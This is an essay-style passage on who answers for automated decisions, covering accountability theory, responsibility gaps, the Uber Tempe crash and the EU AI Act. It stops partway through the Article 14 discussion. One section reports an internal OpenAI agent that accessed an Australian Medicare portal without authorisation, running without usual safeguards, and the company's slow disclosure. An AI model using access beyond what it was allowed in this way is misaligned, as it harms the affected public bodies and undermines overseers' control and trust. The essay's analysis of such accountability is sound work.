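# Human responsibility and accountability for automated decisions: public administration, war and international agreements

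## What the principle says and what it requires

Governments, companies and armed forces let software make decisions that officials and officers used to make, such as who receives a benefit, which traveller a border guard stops or which building a crew strikes. An automated decision is a decision about a person or a target that software makes, or in practice settles, with little or no human judgement. The principle of human responsibility holds that a human being or a human institution answers for every such decision. It appears in data protection law, in debates about weapons and in international texts on AI, often in a single sentence. The principle is easy to agree with, partly because people mean at least three different things by it.

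### Three readings

On the factual reading, the principle means that people always build and deploy automated systems. Porchlight Books' extract from *Against Platforms* says that "behind every algorithm is a human", arguing that every line of code has an author and every author has a manager. Even if a machine wrote the code, someone chose its purpose and someone switched it on, so this reading is hard to deny, but it settles very little. A tenant may be certain that people made the software that rejected her without knowing which people, or where to write to them. Masaar's *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (2026) points out that affected people see the outcome but often cannot tell whether it came from the system's design, a client's use of it or a supplier's work.

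The attribution reading requires the law always to find a person or an institution that answers. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, in *AI & Global Governance* (2018), defends it by analogy with other manufactured products. Bryson argues that either the manufacturer or the owner or operator must answer for the damage, because otherwise malicious developers will avoid responsibility by blaming the system's "autonomy". To the objection that AI is too complex for this, Bryson replies that societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries, although the brains of the people who run them are far more inscrutable than any software. They can do so because accounts and logs record who did what. Bryson cites driverless cars, where the public knew within a week of each fatality what the car had sensed and why it acted as it did.

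The car industry is a favourable example because regulators watch it closely, and Bryson concedes that not all AI meets its standards. The argument therefore shows that responsibility can be attributed when somebody has kept good records, but not that someone can always be held legally responsible. Philosophers call the cases where no one can be held responsible "responsibility gaps". Regulators seem unwilling to accept such gaps as a defence for companies. *La responsabilidad en el mundo de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), a second-hand source from the personal blog Comunicación y conocimiento, quotes a warning from British digital regulators that firms cannot escape their legal duties by blaming AI agents they deployed.

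Under the control reading, which is the most demanding, a human must actually make the decision or be able to change it. Human Rights Watch gave a reason for this in 2019, writing about criminal courts. It accepted that a well-trained algorithm might sentence more "rationally" than a hungry or prejudiced judge, but argued that it offends human dignity to absolve the judge of responsibility for taking away someone's liberty for years. This argument does not depend on the software making mistakes, so more accurate software would not answer it. In the debate on weapons, a similar requirement is called meaningful human control.

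In practice, an arrangement can satisfy one of these readings and fail another. A state could run a fully automatic system and pay compensation for every error, which would satisfy the attribution reading even though nobody controlled any single decision. A clerk might also have full power to overturn a refusal but answer to no one for never using it. Anyone checking whether an agency honours the principle therefore has to find out which reading the agency committed to.

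### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility has two everyday senses. A person is responsible for an act when the act and its consequences are properly attributed to them, and responsible for a task when it is their duty to see it done well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives three conditions for moral responsibility in the first sense: the person had some causal influence on the event, could know and weigh the likely consequences, and was free to act otherwise. Computers make all three conditions harder to apply, most visibly the causal one, since an investigator who traces a computer-related plane crash backwards usually finds many contributing causes.

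Liability is a narrower concept. It is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to suffer a penalty for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that people often confuse liability with responsibility, and the confusion matters because the two can fall on different people. A legislature can make a company pay for damage that no individual in the company could have foreseen, and an engineer may deserve blame for careless work without owing anyone money.

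Accountability is the term that most needs defining. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that it had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His later *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, meaning that an official behaves well and openly, from accountability as a mechanism, meaning an arrangement through which somebody can call that official to account. Only the mechanism can be given a yes-or-no check. Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

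When Bovens wrote, French, Spanish, German, Dutch, Portuguese and Japanese had no exact equivalent of "accountability" and did not separate it from "responsibility". Even if negotiators get "accountability" into the English text of an agreement, a translation may commit the parties to something vaguer.

### A refused benefit claim

Bovens was writing about the European Union, not software, but the definition also applies well to automated decisions. In an invented example, Ana applies for a lone-parent allowance. The only other adult at her address is her brother. Software that the benefits office bought from a supplier compares her record with past cases and estimates an 81 per cent chance that she lives with an undeclared partner. A manager has set the software to propose refusal above 75 per cent. A caseworker with seventy files to clear that day clicks "confirm", and a refusal letter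 goes out in the name of the head of the office.

The actor could be the supplier, the manager, the caseworker or the head of the office. Bovens also allows it to be an organisation, which is by far the best answer for Ana, because she is then owed a reply without first having to work out which employee did what. The actor need not be the one who caused the harm. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) note in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that a legal system may choose someone because they can afford to pay, because of their position in the hierarchy, or because they can give the explanation.

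The forum must be a specific person or body, such as an appeal tribunal, an ombudsman, an audit office or a parliamentary committee. A telephone line whose staff can only read the letter back to Ana is not a forum. A web page describing the software is not one either, which is why Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability but not a substitute for it. The agency must also be obliged to explain itself to the forum, because purely voluntary explanations do not meet the definition.

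The office must then explain the refusal to Ana and justify it. It explains the refusal by telling her that a second adult on the address register pushed up her score. It justifies the refusal by showing why 75 per cent is a defensible threshold and why a pattern in other people's cases is a fair ground for turning down hers. Telling her only that the system returned 81 does neither. Staff can do both only if they understand the system they bought. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) reports that French law requires the body in charge of the processing to master the algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person in detail how it was applied to them. The office must also account for its own conduct, including the purchase, the threshold and the seventy files a day, as well as for the inner workings of the program.

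Questioning requires records. A tribunal will want to know how many refusals above the threshold later proved wrong, and it cannot pursue that question if the contract lets the supplier keep those figures secret. Judgement means that the tribunal can find the refusal unlawful or the threshold unreasonable.

Bovens deliberately avoided the word "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot impose them but still get people their money. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An audit office can expose the failure and leave it to parliament to press the minister. But consequences have to be possible, or the agency is merely passing on information. If the tribunal restores Ana's allowance but nobody changes the threshold, the next woman who lives with her brother will get the same letter. Bovens counts prevention among the purposes of accountability, so correcting Ana's case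 alone achieves only part of what accountability is for.

If the software itself were treated as the actor, it could not face consequences in any sense that matters, though it could perhaps generate an explanation on request. Bryson's reason is that legal deterrence works on beings who suffer when they lose status, liberty or property. Bryson calls the AI legal person "the ultimate shell company" and concludes that nobody should ever present an AI system as a responsible party or a legal entity.

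### From advice to full automation

The same software could have played a much smaller part in Ana's case, or a larger one. At one end of the range, a caseworker reads the file and decides, consulting the program only to check a rule. In what is usually called a decision-support system, the program ranks the files or recommends an outcome, and a human formally decides. With more automation, the recommendation takes effect unless somebody objects within a set time, or it takes effect at once and a person reviews it only if Ana appeals. At the other end of the range, no person reviews the decision, even after it takes effect.

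Where a system falls on this range depends less on the code than on how the office works, so it can change even when the program doesn't. A caseworker with seventy files in an eight-hour day has just under seven minutes for each. With ten files, the same caseworker might have telephoned Ana and heard about the brother.

The click therefore shows only that the caseworker decided on paper. If she could see the score but not the reasons for it, had seven minutes, and had to write a justification only when she disagreed, then in practice the software's score determined the outcome and she recorded it. To classify the case, an auditor would want to know what information she had besides the score, whether she had the authority to depart from it, and how often anyone in the office does.

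Guillaud (2026), in *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, retells an example from the researcher Antonio Aloisi, whom an airline had put on a waiting list after its algorithm sold more tickets than the plane had seats. Staff were at the gate to help, but the two free seats went to the first two names on the list, regardless of anyone's circumstances. The staff were the last step in the chain and could only follow the procedure. This is one traveller's anecdote. Clerks bound by a rigid paper rule would have done the same, which arguably strengthens the point. The passengers lacked a person with discretion, and having a human present does not by itself provide that.

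### Where the ideas come from

France wrote a version of the control reading into its data protection act of 6 January 1978. The Sénat had adopted the final text as the *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977). The second article prohibits courts from basing any decision that involves an assessment of human behaviour, even in part, on an automated profile of the person. It prohibits administrative and private decisions of that kind only if the profile is their *sole* basis, so an official may use one when something else also supports the outcome. The third article gives people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them, which is close to what Bovens would later call explanation and questioning.

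The decision to refuse Ana would come under the administrative rule because the software assessed how she lives. A program that only calculated her allowance from her declared income would fall outside the rule. It is unclear whether the caseworker's click counts as a second basis for the decision, and the 1978 text has no test for this.

*Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) traces the European Union's 1995 provision on automated decisions, which some lawyers call the Kafka provision, back to the French act. The provision's successor, Article 22 of the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Much real automation supplements human judgement and so appears to escape the rule, as *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) observes. The EU's Court of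 Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Still, the word "solely" gives an agency a reason to have someone click to approve an automated decision so that the rule doesn't apply. France kept its stricter ban for courts in its 2018 reform, which widened the exceptions for other decisions, according to *Can everyday AI be ethical* (2018).

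The origin of the best-known statement of the control reading is much less certain. It is a slide, supposedly from an internal IBM training course in 1979, with the argument that because "a computer can never be held accountable", no computer may ever make a management decision. According to Willison (2025), *A computer can never be held accountable*, the image seems to have first appeared online in February 2017, in a post by a Twitter user who later reported that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's corporate archive searched several times and could not find it, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. According to a post on the forum Metabunk, IBM's own website nonetheless quoted the line in January 2025 as coming from an "IBM Training Manual, 1979". The slide may well be genuine, but it is more accurate to describe it as "attributed to"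 IBM.

Its logic is as questionable as its origin. The premise is sound, for the reason Bryson gives. But the conclusion follows only if whoever makes a decision must also answer for it, and under the attribution reading someone else can. A commenter in the same Metabunk thread saw this problem, noting that whoever delegated authority to the tool is certainly accountable.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum asked why, if there are always people behind a machine, so often nobody answers for what it does. She identified four barriers to accountability and later revisited them for machine learning in a paper with Cooper and colleagues. The analysis starts from the idea that people deserve blame for harm when they caused it and were at fault, and each barrier interferes with that judgement differently.

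- **Many hands.** So many people contribute that no one can isolate the cause. A company has no single person in charge of every development choice, separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and hardware can fail as well. Machine learning adds models that another company trained for general purposes, each the product of many hands already. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing the harm through all this as a technical problem that people can solve.
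- **"Bugs".** Developers present errors as a natural hazard of software, which hides fault. The excuse has become more plausible, because a statistical model is supposed to be wrong some of the time. If a skin-cancer detector promises 94 per cent accuracy, its makers can call any single missed tumour expected, and if accuracy then drops they can call the drop a bug when the real cause was negligence.
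- **The computer as scapegoat.** Once people have the machine as an explanation, they stop looking for a human one. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting.
- **Ownership without liability.** Software firms keep the rights in their product and use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what it does. Here the harm may be perfectly traceable, and the contract cuts the link anyway.

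All four predate machine learning. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* applies them to a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The US Food and Drug Administration afterwards restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment. In Ana's case, the supplier can point to the threshold the manager set, the manager can point to the supplier's model, and the caseworker can point to the screen.

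## Deciding who answers for an automated decision

Ana's supplier, manager and caseworker can keep blaming one another as long as the only question is whose fault it was. An official who has to settle the matter will get further by listing everyone in the chain and asking narrower questions about each of them.

### Mapping the chain

It is best to list the roles before naming the people who fill them, because roles are easier to find. Most public systems have seven: the legislator who allowed the automation, the official who commissioned the system, the developer, the supplier of the data, the body that deploys the system, the operator who handles its output and the reviewer who hears complaints. One person may fill two roles, but a role that nobody fills is a problem.

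The official then asks what each of them controlled, what they knew or should have known, and what duty they had. Control and knowledge are the usual conditions for blame. Duty needs a separate column because someone can owe Ana an answer without being to blame.

Suppose that in Ana's case the supplier tested its model on couples and on people living alone, but never on adults who share a home with a relative. Suppose also that the office's review team told the manager last spring that it had reversed one in five challenged refusals.

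| Role | In Ana's case | Controlled | Knew or should have known | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator | Parliament | Whether software may propose refusals | That these claims turn on private facts no database holds | Provide a right of appeal |
| Commissioning official | Head of purchasing | The contract, including access to error figures | That the office would need those figures | Buy a system the office can explain |
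| Developer | The supplier | The model and its tests | That it had never tested shared family homes | Disclose known limits |
| Data supplier | The address register | The accuracy of its entries | That entries do not record relationships | Keep entries correct and state what they omit |
| Deploying body | The benefits office, through its manager | The 75 per cent threshold and the seventy files a day | That one challenged refusal in five was wrong | Decide claims lawfully and give reasons |
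| Operator | The caseworker | One click, with seven minutes to make it | The score, but not the reasons for it | Check the file before confirming |
| Reviewer | The review team | The outcome of each complaint | The pattern of wrong refusals | Correct the case and report the pattern |

It is fairest to blame the manager, who had the power to change the threshold, a report that gave a reason to change it, and a duty to get claims right. The caseworker had a duty to check the file but hardly any means of doing so, and this table would support her defence at a hearing if the office disciplines her. The supplier's share of the blame depends on whether it told the office about the missing tests. The office still owes Ana her answer, however the blame is divided.

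When someone in the chain says "I could not have known", the official should look for another person who had a duty to tell them. The manager could not have guessed that the supplier had skipped shared family homes. If the supplier disclosed this and the office ignored it, the office is at fault. If the supplier had a duty to disclose it and kept quiet, the supplier is at fault. If nobody had that duty, the fault lies in the contract, and the head of purchasing has to explain why. An agency can do this before launch, when it can still rewrite the contract.

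Suppose the map is complete and shows that the threshold was reasonable given the accuracy the supplier advertised, that the supplier had measured this accuracy honestly, and that seventy files a day was normal for such offices. Then nobody did anything very wrong, even though Ana lost her allowance. This is the problem of many hands, which the political scientist Dennis Thompson described in 1980 when writing about public officials. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, give a longer chain for a car with automated driving. It includes the driver, the manufacturer, one company that supplies the digital systems and another that supplies the machine learning, other drivers whose trips provide data, and agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. They point out that bureaucracies and corporations had this problem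 before machine learning existed.

When many people contribute to a decision, the necessary knowledge usually exists but is scattered among people who never shared it. A natural remedy is to treat the organisation as the one that knew. This does not work if nobody had the knowledge, and some philosophers argue that learning machines put people in this position.

### The argument that nobody can answer

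The best-known version comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It starts from an ordinary rule about machines: the operator answers if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, the person who lit it is responsible. If it explodes, the maker is. The operating manual, or common knowledge in the case of candles, tells users what to expect and so passes control from the maker to them. The argument then runs as follows:

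1. It is just to hold people responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it is in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Neither of them therefore has enough control over some of its actions to answer for them justly.
4. Society is not going to give up such machines.
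5. So there will be more and more harm for which nobody can justly answer.

In one of the paper's examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and a costly meeting goes ahead without him. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum but still be unable to predict what the lift will do on a given afternoon. Since the lift learns by trial and error, errors are part of how it works. Matthias also considers a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Having a human expert check each diagnosis would not solve the problem, because a clinic with such an expert would not need the program.

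The premise about prediction is weaker than it looks, because the manufacturer can predict that the lift will sometimes strand people, even though it cannot predict this particular delay. People often blame one another on that basis. They would blame a restaurant that leaves chicken out all afternoon, although it cannot know which customer will fall ill. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, which allows that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising their dangers. Many systems also don't learn after delivery. If the model from Ana's supplier did not change after the office installed it, the argument applies only to the extent that the model was too opaque for anyone to understand.

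Harm without a culprit is not new. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth loses a remotely driven Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Learning machines would make such cases common, perhaps in places where people are used to being told who is responsible.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007), with a more drastic conclusion. The argument can be set out like this:

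1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, for reasons that its programmers did not give it and its commander does not control.
3. Programmers who warned the army about this are not to blame for what the weapon then chooses.
4. A commander who could not determine the choice is not to blame for it either.
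5. The weapon cannot answer, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
6. Using such weapons is therefore unethical.

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) summarises the conclusion as a violation of fundamental requirements of moral responsibility in warfare. Command responsibility, a commander's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, does not obviously help, because a weapon is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. But the argument applies only to weapons independent enough to make the premise about targets true. If a missile follows a search pattern its crew selected, the crew and its commander are responsible, as they would be for artillery fire.

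### Gaps in blame and gaps in explanation

Both arguments are about blame. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, having no one to blame is only one of four kinds of responsibility gap. They call it the culpability gap, and their example is an avoidable road crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented.

They describe a moral accountability gap, in which people can no longer explain their conduct to each other, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from software. The public accountability gap opens when discretion moves from officials, who owe explanations to a public forum, to IT experts and data analysts, often in private companies whose work the public cannot easily examine. The active responsibility gap exists before anything has gone wrong, when engineers or managers look only at a system's technical benefits and do not see preventing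 harm as part of their job.

An agency can close one of these gaps and leave the others open. Ana's office could discipline the manager and compensate Ana, but a caseworker the following week would still be unable to explain a score. The chain table is good for finding culpability and missing duties to explain, but not the active responsibility gap, because a duty may exist on paper while the person who has it thinks it belongs to someone else. Finding that gap requires asking the people named in the table what they think their duties are.

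Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also explain why it matters when no one can be blamed, even if victims are compensated. People who can count on a legitimate excuse have less reason to take care, and the public has no proper target for its anger. The point about incentives is plausible, but they argue for it without measuring the effect.

### Replies to the gap argument

A common reply is that responsibility lies with whoever decided to use the machine. Johannes Himmelreich, in "Responsibility for Killer Robots" (2019), argues that commanders do have control over the harm autonomous weapons do, and that they can be responsible for it because they are in command. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) gives a simpler version, in which the control condition still holds because the commander could choose whether to activate the weapon.

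This answers the claim that nobody had control, but it does not show that anybody had the necessary knowledge. Someone who lights a candle without knowing it is defective chooses to light it, but nobody blames them when it explodes. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer (2017) argue that everyday ideas of responsibility also cover cases where knowledge is missing. Roughly, if the people who deployed a machine knew that it might do harm in ways they couldn't foresee, they took a risk and are responsible for taking it. If they had no way of knowing, the harm was an ordinary accident. On this view, the unpredictability of learning machines is a reason to hold the people who use them responsible, because they knew about it.

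That seems right, but it doesn't cover every case, because people who knowingly take a small and reasonable risk deserve little blame even if the result is terrible. A commander might test a weapon thoroughly, use it only where civilians are very unlikely to be, and still kill a family. Sparrow could reply that holding the commander responsible for taking a reasonable risk still leaves nobody responsible for the deaths.

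Daniel Tigard, in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021), disputes the premise that responsibility always requires control and knowledge. Tigard argues that responsibility takes several forms, and that people can demand an explanation or a correction where blame would be out of place. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sorts the debate into "fatalists", who think the gap is irresolvable, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can handle the problem. It places Tigard between them because his account includes this corrective, forward-looking form of responsibility. His reply works well for Ana, who mainly wants her allowance and an explanation. It reduces the importance of Matthias's claim about blame more than it refutes it.

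Maximilian Kiener (2022) grants that the responsibility gap exists and asks whether a person can voluntarily fill it. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had earlier proposed that commanders accept in advance liability to blame and punishment for whatever their autonomous weapons do. Kiener rejects this and defends the more modest claim that people can make themselves answerable for the harm, before or after it happens. This addresses the premise that it would be unjust to make anyone answer, since people who volunteer have little ground to complain of unfairness. It is also the easiest of these ideas for an agency to adopt. Before the system goes live, a named senior official signs an undertaking to explain its decisions to the tribunal. The official must sign voluntarily and have power over the system, because it would again be unfair if a manager told a caseworker to sign.

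Sparrow's conclusion that nobody should use the weapons depends on the assumption that a responsibility gap is always bad. John Danaher questions that assumption in "Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps" (2022). Some choices are tragic, meaning that every option involves a serious moral loss, and carrying responsibility for them harms the people who have to choose. Deciding which of two patients gets the last ventilator might be one. Delegating such a choice to a machine could be worth the loss of a responsible human. Even if this is true, it applies to few administrative decisions. Refusing Ana was not a tragic choice, since a phone call would have settled the matter. Danaher's argument supports less blame in some cases but not less accountability, because a hospital that delegated the ventilator decision would still owe both families an explanation of the rule it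 had adopted.

All these replies leave only a fairly narrow set of cases, in which a machine causes harm even though someone had disclosed its risks, weighed them sensibly and guarded against them. In these cases it may be more useful to ask who should pay for the harm than who is to blame.

### Blaming the nearest person

The opposite mistake is to blame somebody too quickly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note Danaher's 2016 warning that people who want someone to blame but have no proper candidate may settle for a scapegoat. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the usual scapegoat a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a collision to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, a human operator with little control takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

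Armies tend to distinguish "good apples", soldiers who do their duty, from "bad apples", who knowingly break the rules. *Meaningful human command* (2023) suggests that there may also be "cooked" apples, sane and well-meaning soldiers put in a position to take the blame by a complex information environment. Its conditions for holding a person responsible are also a good test for any operator: freedom to decide, knowledge of the situation and the ability to act on a decision in time.

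The usual test case is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by an automated test car operated by Uber on 18 March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was sitting behind the wheel to take over if the system failed, and had been looking at a phone. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Vasquez's failure to watch the road was the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about the complacency that sets in when people monitor a machine that rarely fails. This complacency is related to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other evidence.

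Responsibility for the crash seems to extend well beyond that one finding. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one. The board also criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight of the testing.

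Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez passes most of the test for responsibility, as an operator whose whole job was to watch the road and who was free to do so. Hers was the only criminal conviction, although the company had made the choices that left one bored person as the last safeguard. Bryson chose driverless cars as the model of accountable AI eight months after this crash. The public did learn a great deal about the crash, but the company answered for it only through a settlement and a critical report.

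### Fault, institutions, strict liability and machine persons

A legislature can decide in advance who will have to answer, in several ways. One is to rely on individual fault, which keeps the function of blame that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci value most, discouraging people from doing the same thing again. This suits cases like that of Ana's manager, where one person had both the knowledge and the power to act. It works badly when decisions are scattered among many people, because the operator's part is often the easiest to prove, and so it tends to produce crumple zones.

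Under institutional responsibility, the organisation answers for what its staff and software did together. It is treated as knowing both what the supplier told the purchasing department and what the review team told the manager. Bryson would also reverse the burden of proof, so that organisations are liable unless they can show due diligence. They would need logs of who wrote which code, when and why, records of testing before release, and monitoring while the system is in use. This is sensible because the organisation holds the evidence. The weakness, at least for public bodies, is that taxpayers fund the compensation, as they did when Australia settled with the victims of Robodebt, its unlawful automated debt-recovery scheme. Paying may not change anything inside the office. An institution that answers to Ana therefore still needs the chain table to work out who on the inside must do what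 differently.

Strict liability obliges someone to pay for harm whether or not they were careless. It fits the learning lift well, because the executive's company would not have to show that anyone could have predicted the delay. Matthias notes that taxes and insurance already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Strict liability also gives whoever deploys a risky system a reason to consider the possible harm first. But it provides only compensation, so under a pure strict-liability rule Ana would get a payment and never learn why the office refused her. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "legal solutionism" for the belief that new legal tools can solve the whole problem on their own.

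The most radical option is to make the machine itself liable. In a resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, a special legal status for robots. The most sophisticated autonomous robots would be "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. Companies are already legal persons without being human, and a robot could in principle be backed by a fund or an insurance policy.

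More than 150 experts in law, robotics and ethics objected to legal personality for AI systems in an open letter in 2018. The European Commission did not adopt the idea, and in 2019 an expert group it had set up on liability concluded that it was not needed. Parliament itself then dropped the idea in its October 2020 resolution on civil liability for AI, reasoning that harm from AI systems nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

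The practical objection to electronic persons is that a robot has only the assets somebody gives it, so a victim's compensation would depend on its owner's generosity. Compulsory insurance for the owner would compensate the victim just as well, without letting the owner escape liability once the money runs out. Bryson makes the same point about evasion by comparing an electronic person to a shell company.

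For most public decisions, it is probably best to hold the institution responsible to the citizen, and to find individuals at fault only if they had real control and knowledge. Strict liability is a useful addition where a system can physically injure people and carelessness would be hard to prove.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make responsibility harder to assign because they may do harm that no human requested. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent working on a request to research medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation and retrieved some non-public data. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that it did not access individuals' medical records.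 Digital Journal's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), a news agency report on other attacks by OpenAI models, called responsibility for what AI does on its own an "untested" legal question.

The chain of responsibility is unusually short, because OpenAI developed, deployed and operated the agent, and no Australian body had commissioned or deployed it. This removes most of the many-hands problem, at least from an outsider's point of view. OpenAI also had the kind of control that matters for the reply about deployment, because, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was running without the safeguards typical of the company's public models.

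Knowledge is harder to prove. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that the main US hacking statute requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI had told its agents to break into anything. The law professor Paul Ohm told a US Senate hearing that the reports on incidents in July and August would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". This shows how serious the conduct was, but the substitution adds the human intent that the statute requires and that was missing. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that the excuse can work only once, because after a second or third incident no company can say that it didn't know its agents might do this.

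The excuse is strongest for the Medicare breach, which happened in June, before the events Ohm described, but it is still not very strong. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, an official inquiry by the prime minister's department, observes that incidents of this kind "were warnings months ago". A warning may not prove that OpenAI knew what its agent would do, but it supports the claim that the company should have known this could happen.

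The delay in telling anyone is much easier to judge, because no machine caused it. The emails and messages described by Information Age show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after the security team had recorded it. It emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and agency staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later.

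The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not find out until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September, 96 days after it happened. PM&C judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's initial disclosure inadequate. It also faulted government agencies, which had designed their procedures for malicious attacks and were not equipped to recognise a novel incident of this kind. Australian officials are therefore part of the chain of responsibility for the delay, though not for the breach.

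OpenAI eventually apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and wrote that it intended to "take accountability", partly by helping Australia develop ways of handling such incidents. This is close to what Kiener means by making oneself answerable after the harm. In Bovens's sense, however, nobody can take accountability alone, because a forum must be able to ask questions that the actor did not choose. Parliament provided such a forum on 6 October, when the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Sydney. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, drew attention to the absence of the chief executive, Sam Altman. The company admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by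 Australian inquiry* (2026).

Consequences have been slower. In September, Albanese said that OpenAI would face legal consequences (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*). On 10 November, a journalist asked whether the company had escaped criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law, and Albanese did not answer directly. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports this exchange and the government's plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator and significant penalties for companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The government expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

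The official review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would examine the company's precautions and would not have to show that anyone intended or foresaw the particular act, the question on which both the US hacking statute and Matthias's argument depend. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

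## Giving the responsible human real power over the decision

When public bodies use software to decide on benefits or visas, they usually try to prevent harm by having a person check the output before it takes effect. Whether anyone can fairly blame that person for a wrong decision depends on what the agency gave them to work with. The caseworker who refused Ana's allowance had very little to work with.

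### What the reviewer needs

The caseworker saw a score of 81. To judge it, she also needed the reasons behind it, Ana's file, and a warning about the gap in the supplier's tests. She needed enough competence to know that, even if the estimate was accurate, about one in five people with that score has no partner. She also needed time for a phone call and the authority to grant the claim herself, because a reviewer who can only pass her doubts to someone else does not control the decision.

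The last condition, that she suffers no penalty for disagreeing, is the easiest to miss because agencies rarely forbid overrides. Instead, they make overriding the software harder and riskier than agreeing with it. An override may need a written justification and a supervisor's signature, and the caseworker falls behind her target while she gets them. If she overrides the software and is wrong, the mistake is visibly hers, whereas a wrong confirmation looks like the software's mistake. An office can remove most of this imbalance by asking for a short reason either way and by assessing staff on accuracy instead of speed.

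A reviewer who lacks one of these things still has some responsibility. The caseworker could not have found out about the brother in seven minutes, but she could have told her manager that seven minutes was too short. Once the office has provided everything on the list, it can reasonably blame her for not looking.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems by risk, makes some of these conditions legal duties. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, who uses it. In Ana's case, the supplier is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as of 27 July 2026, has five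 paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, including through suitable interface tools. A screen with a score and a "confirm" button would probably not meet this requirement.

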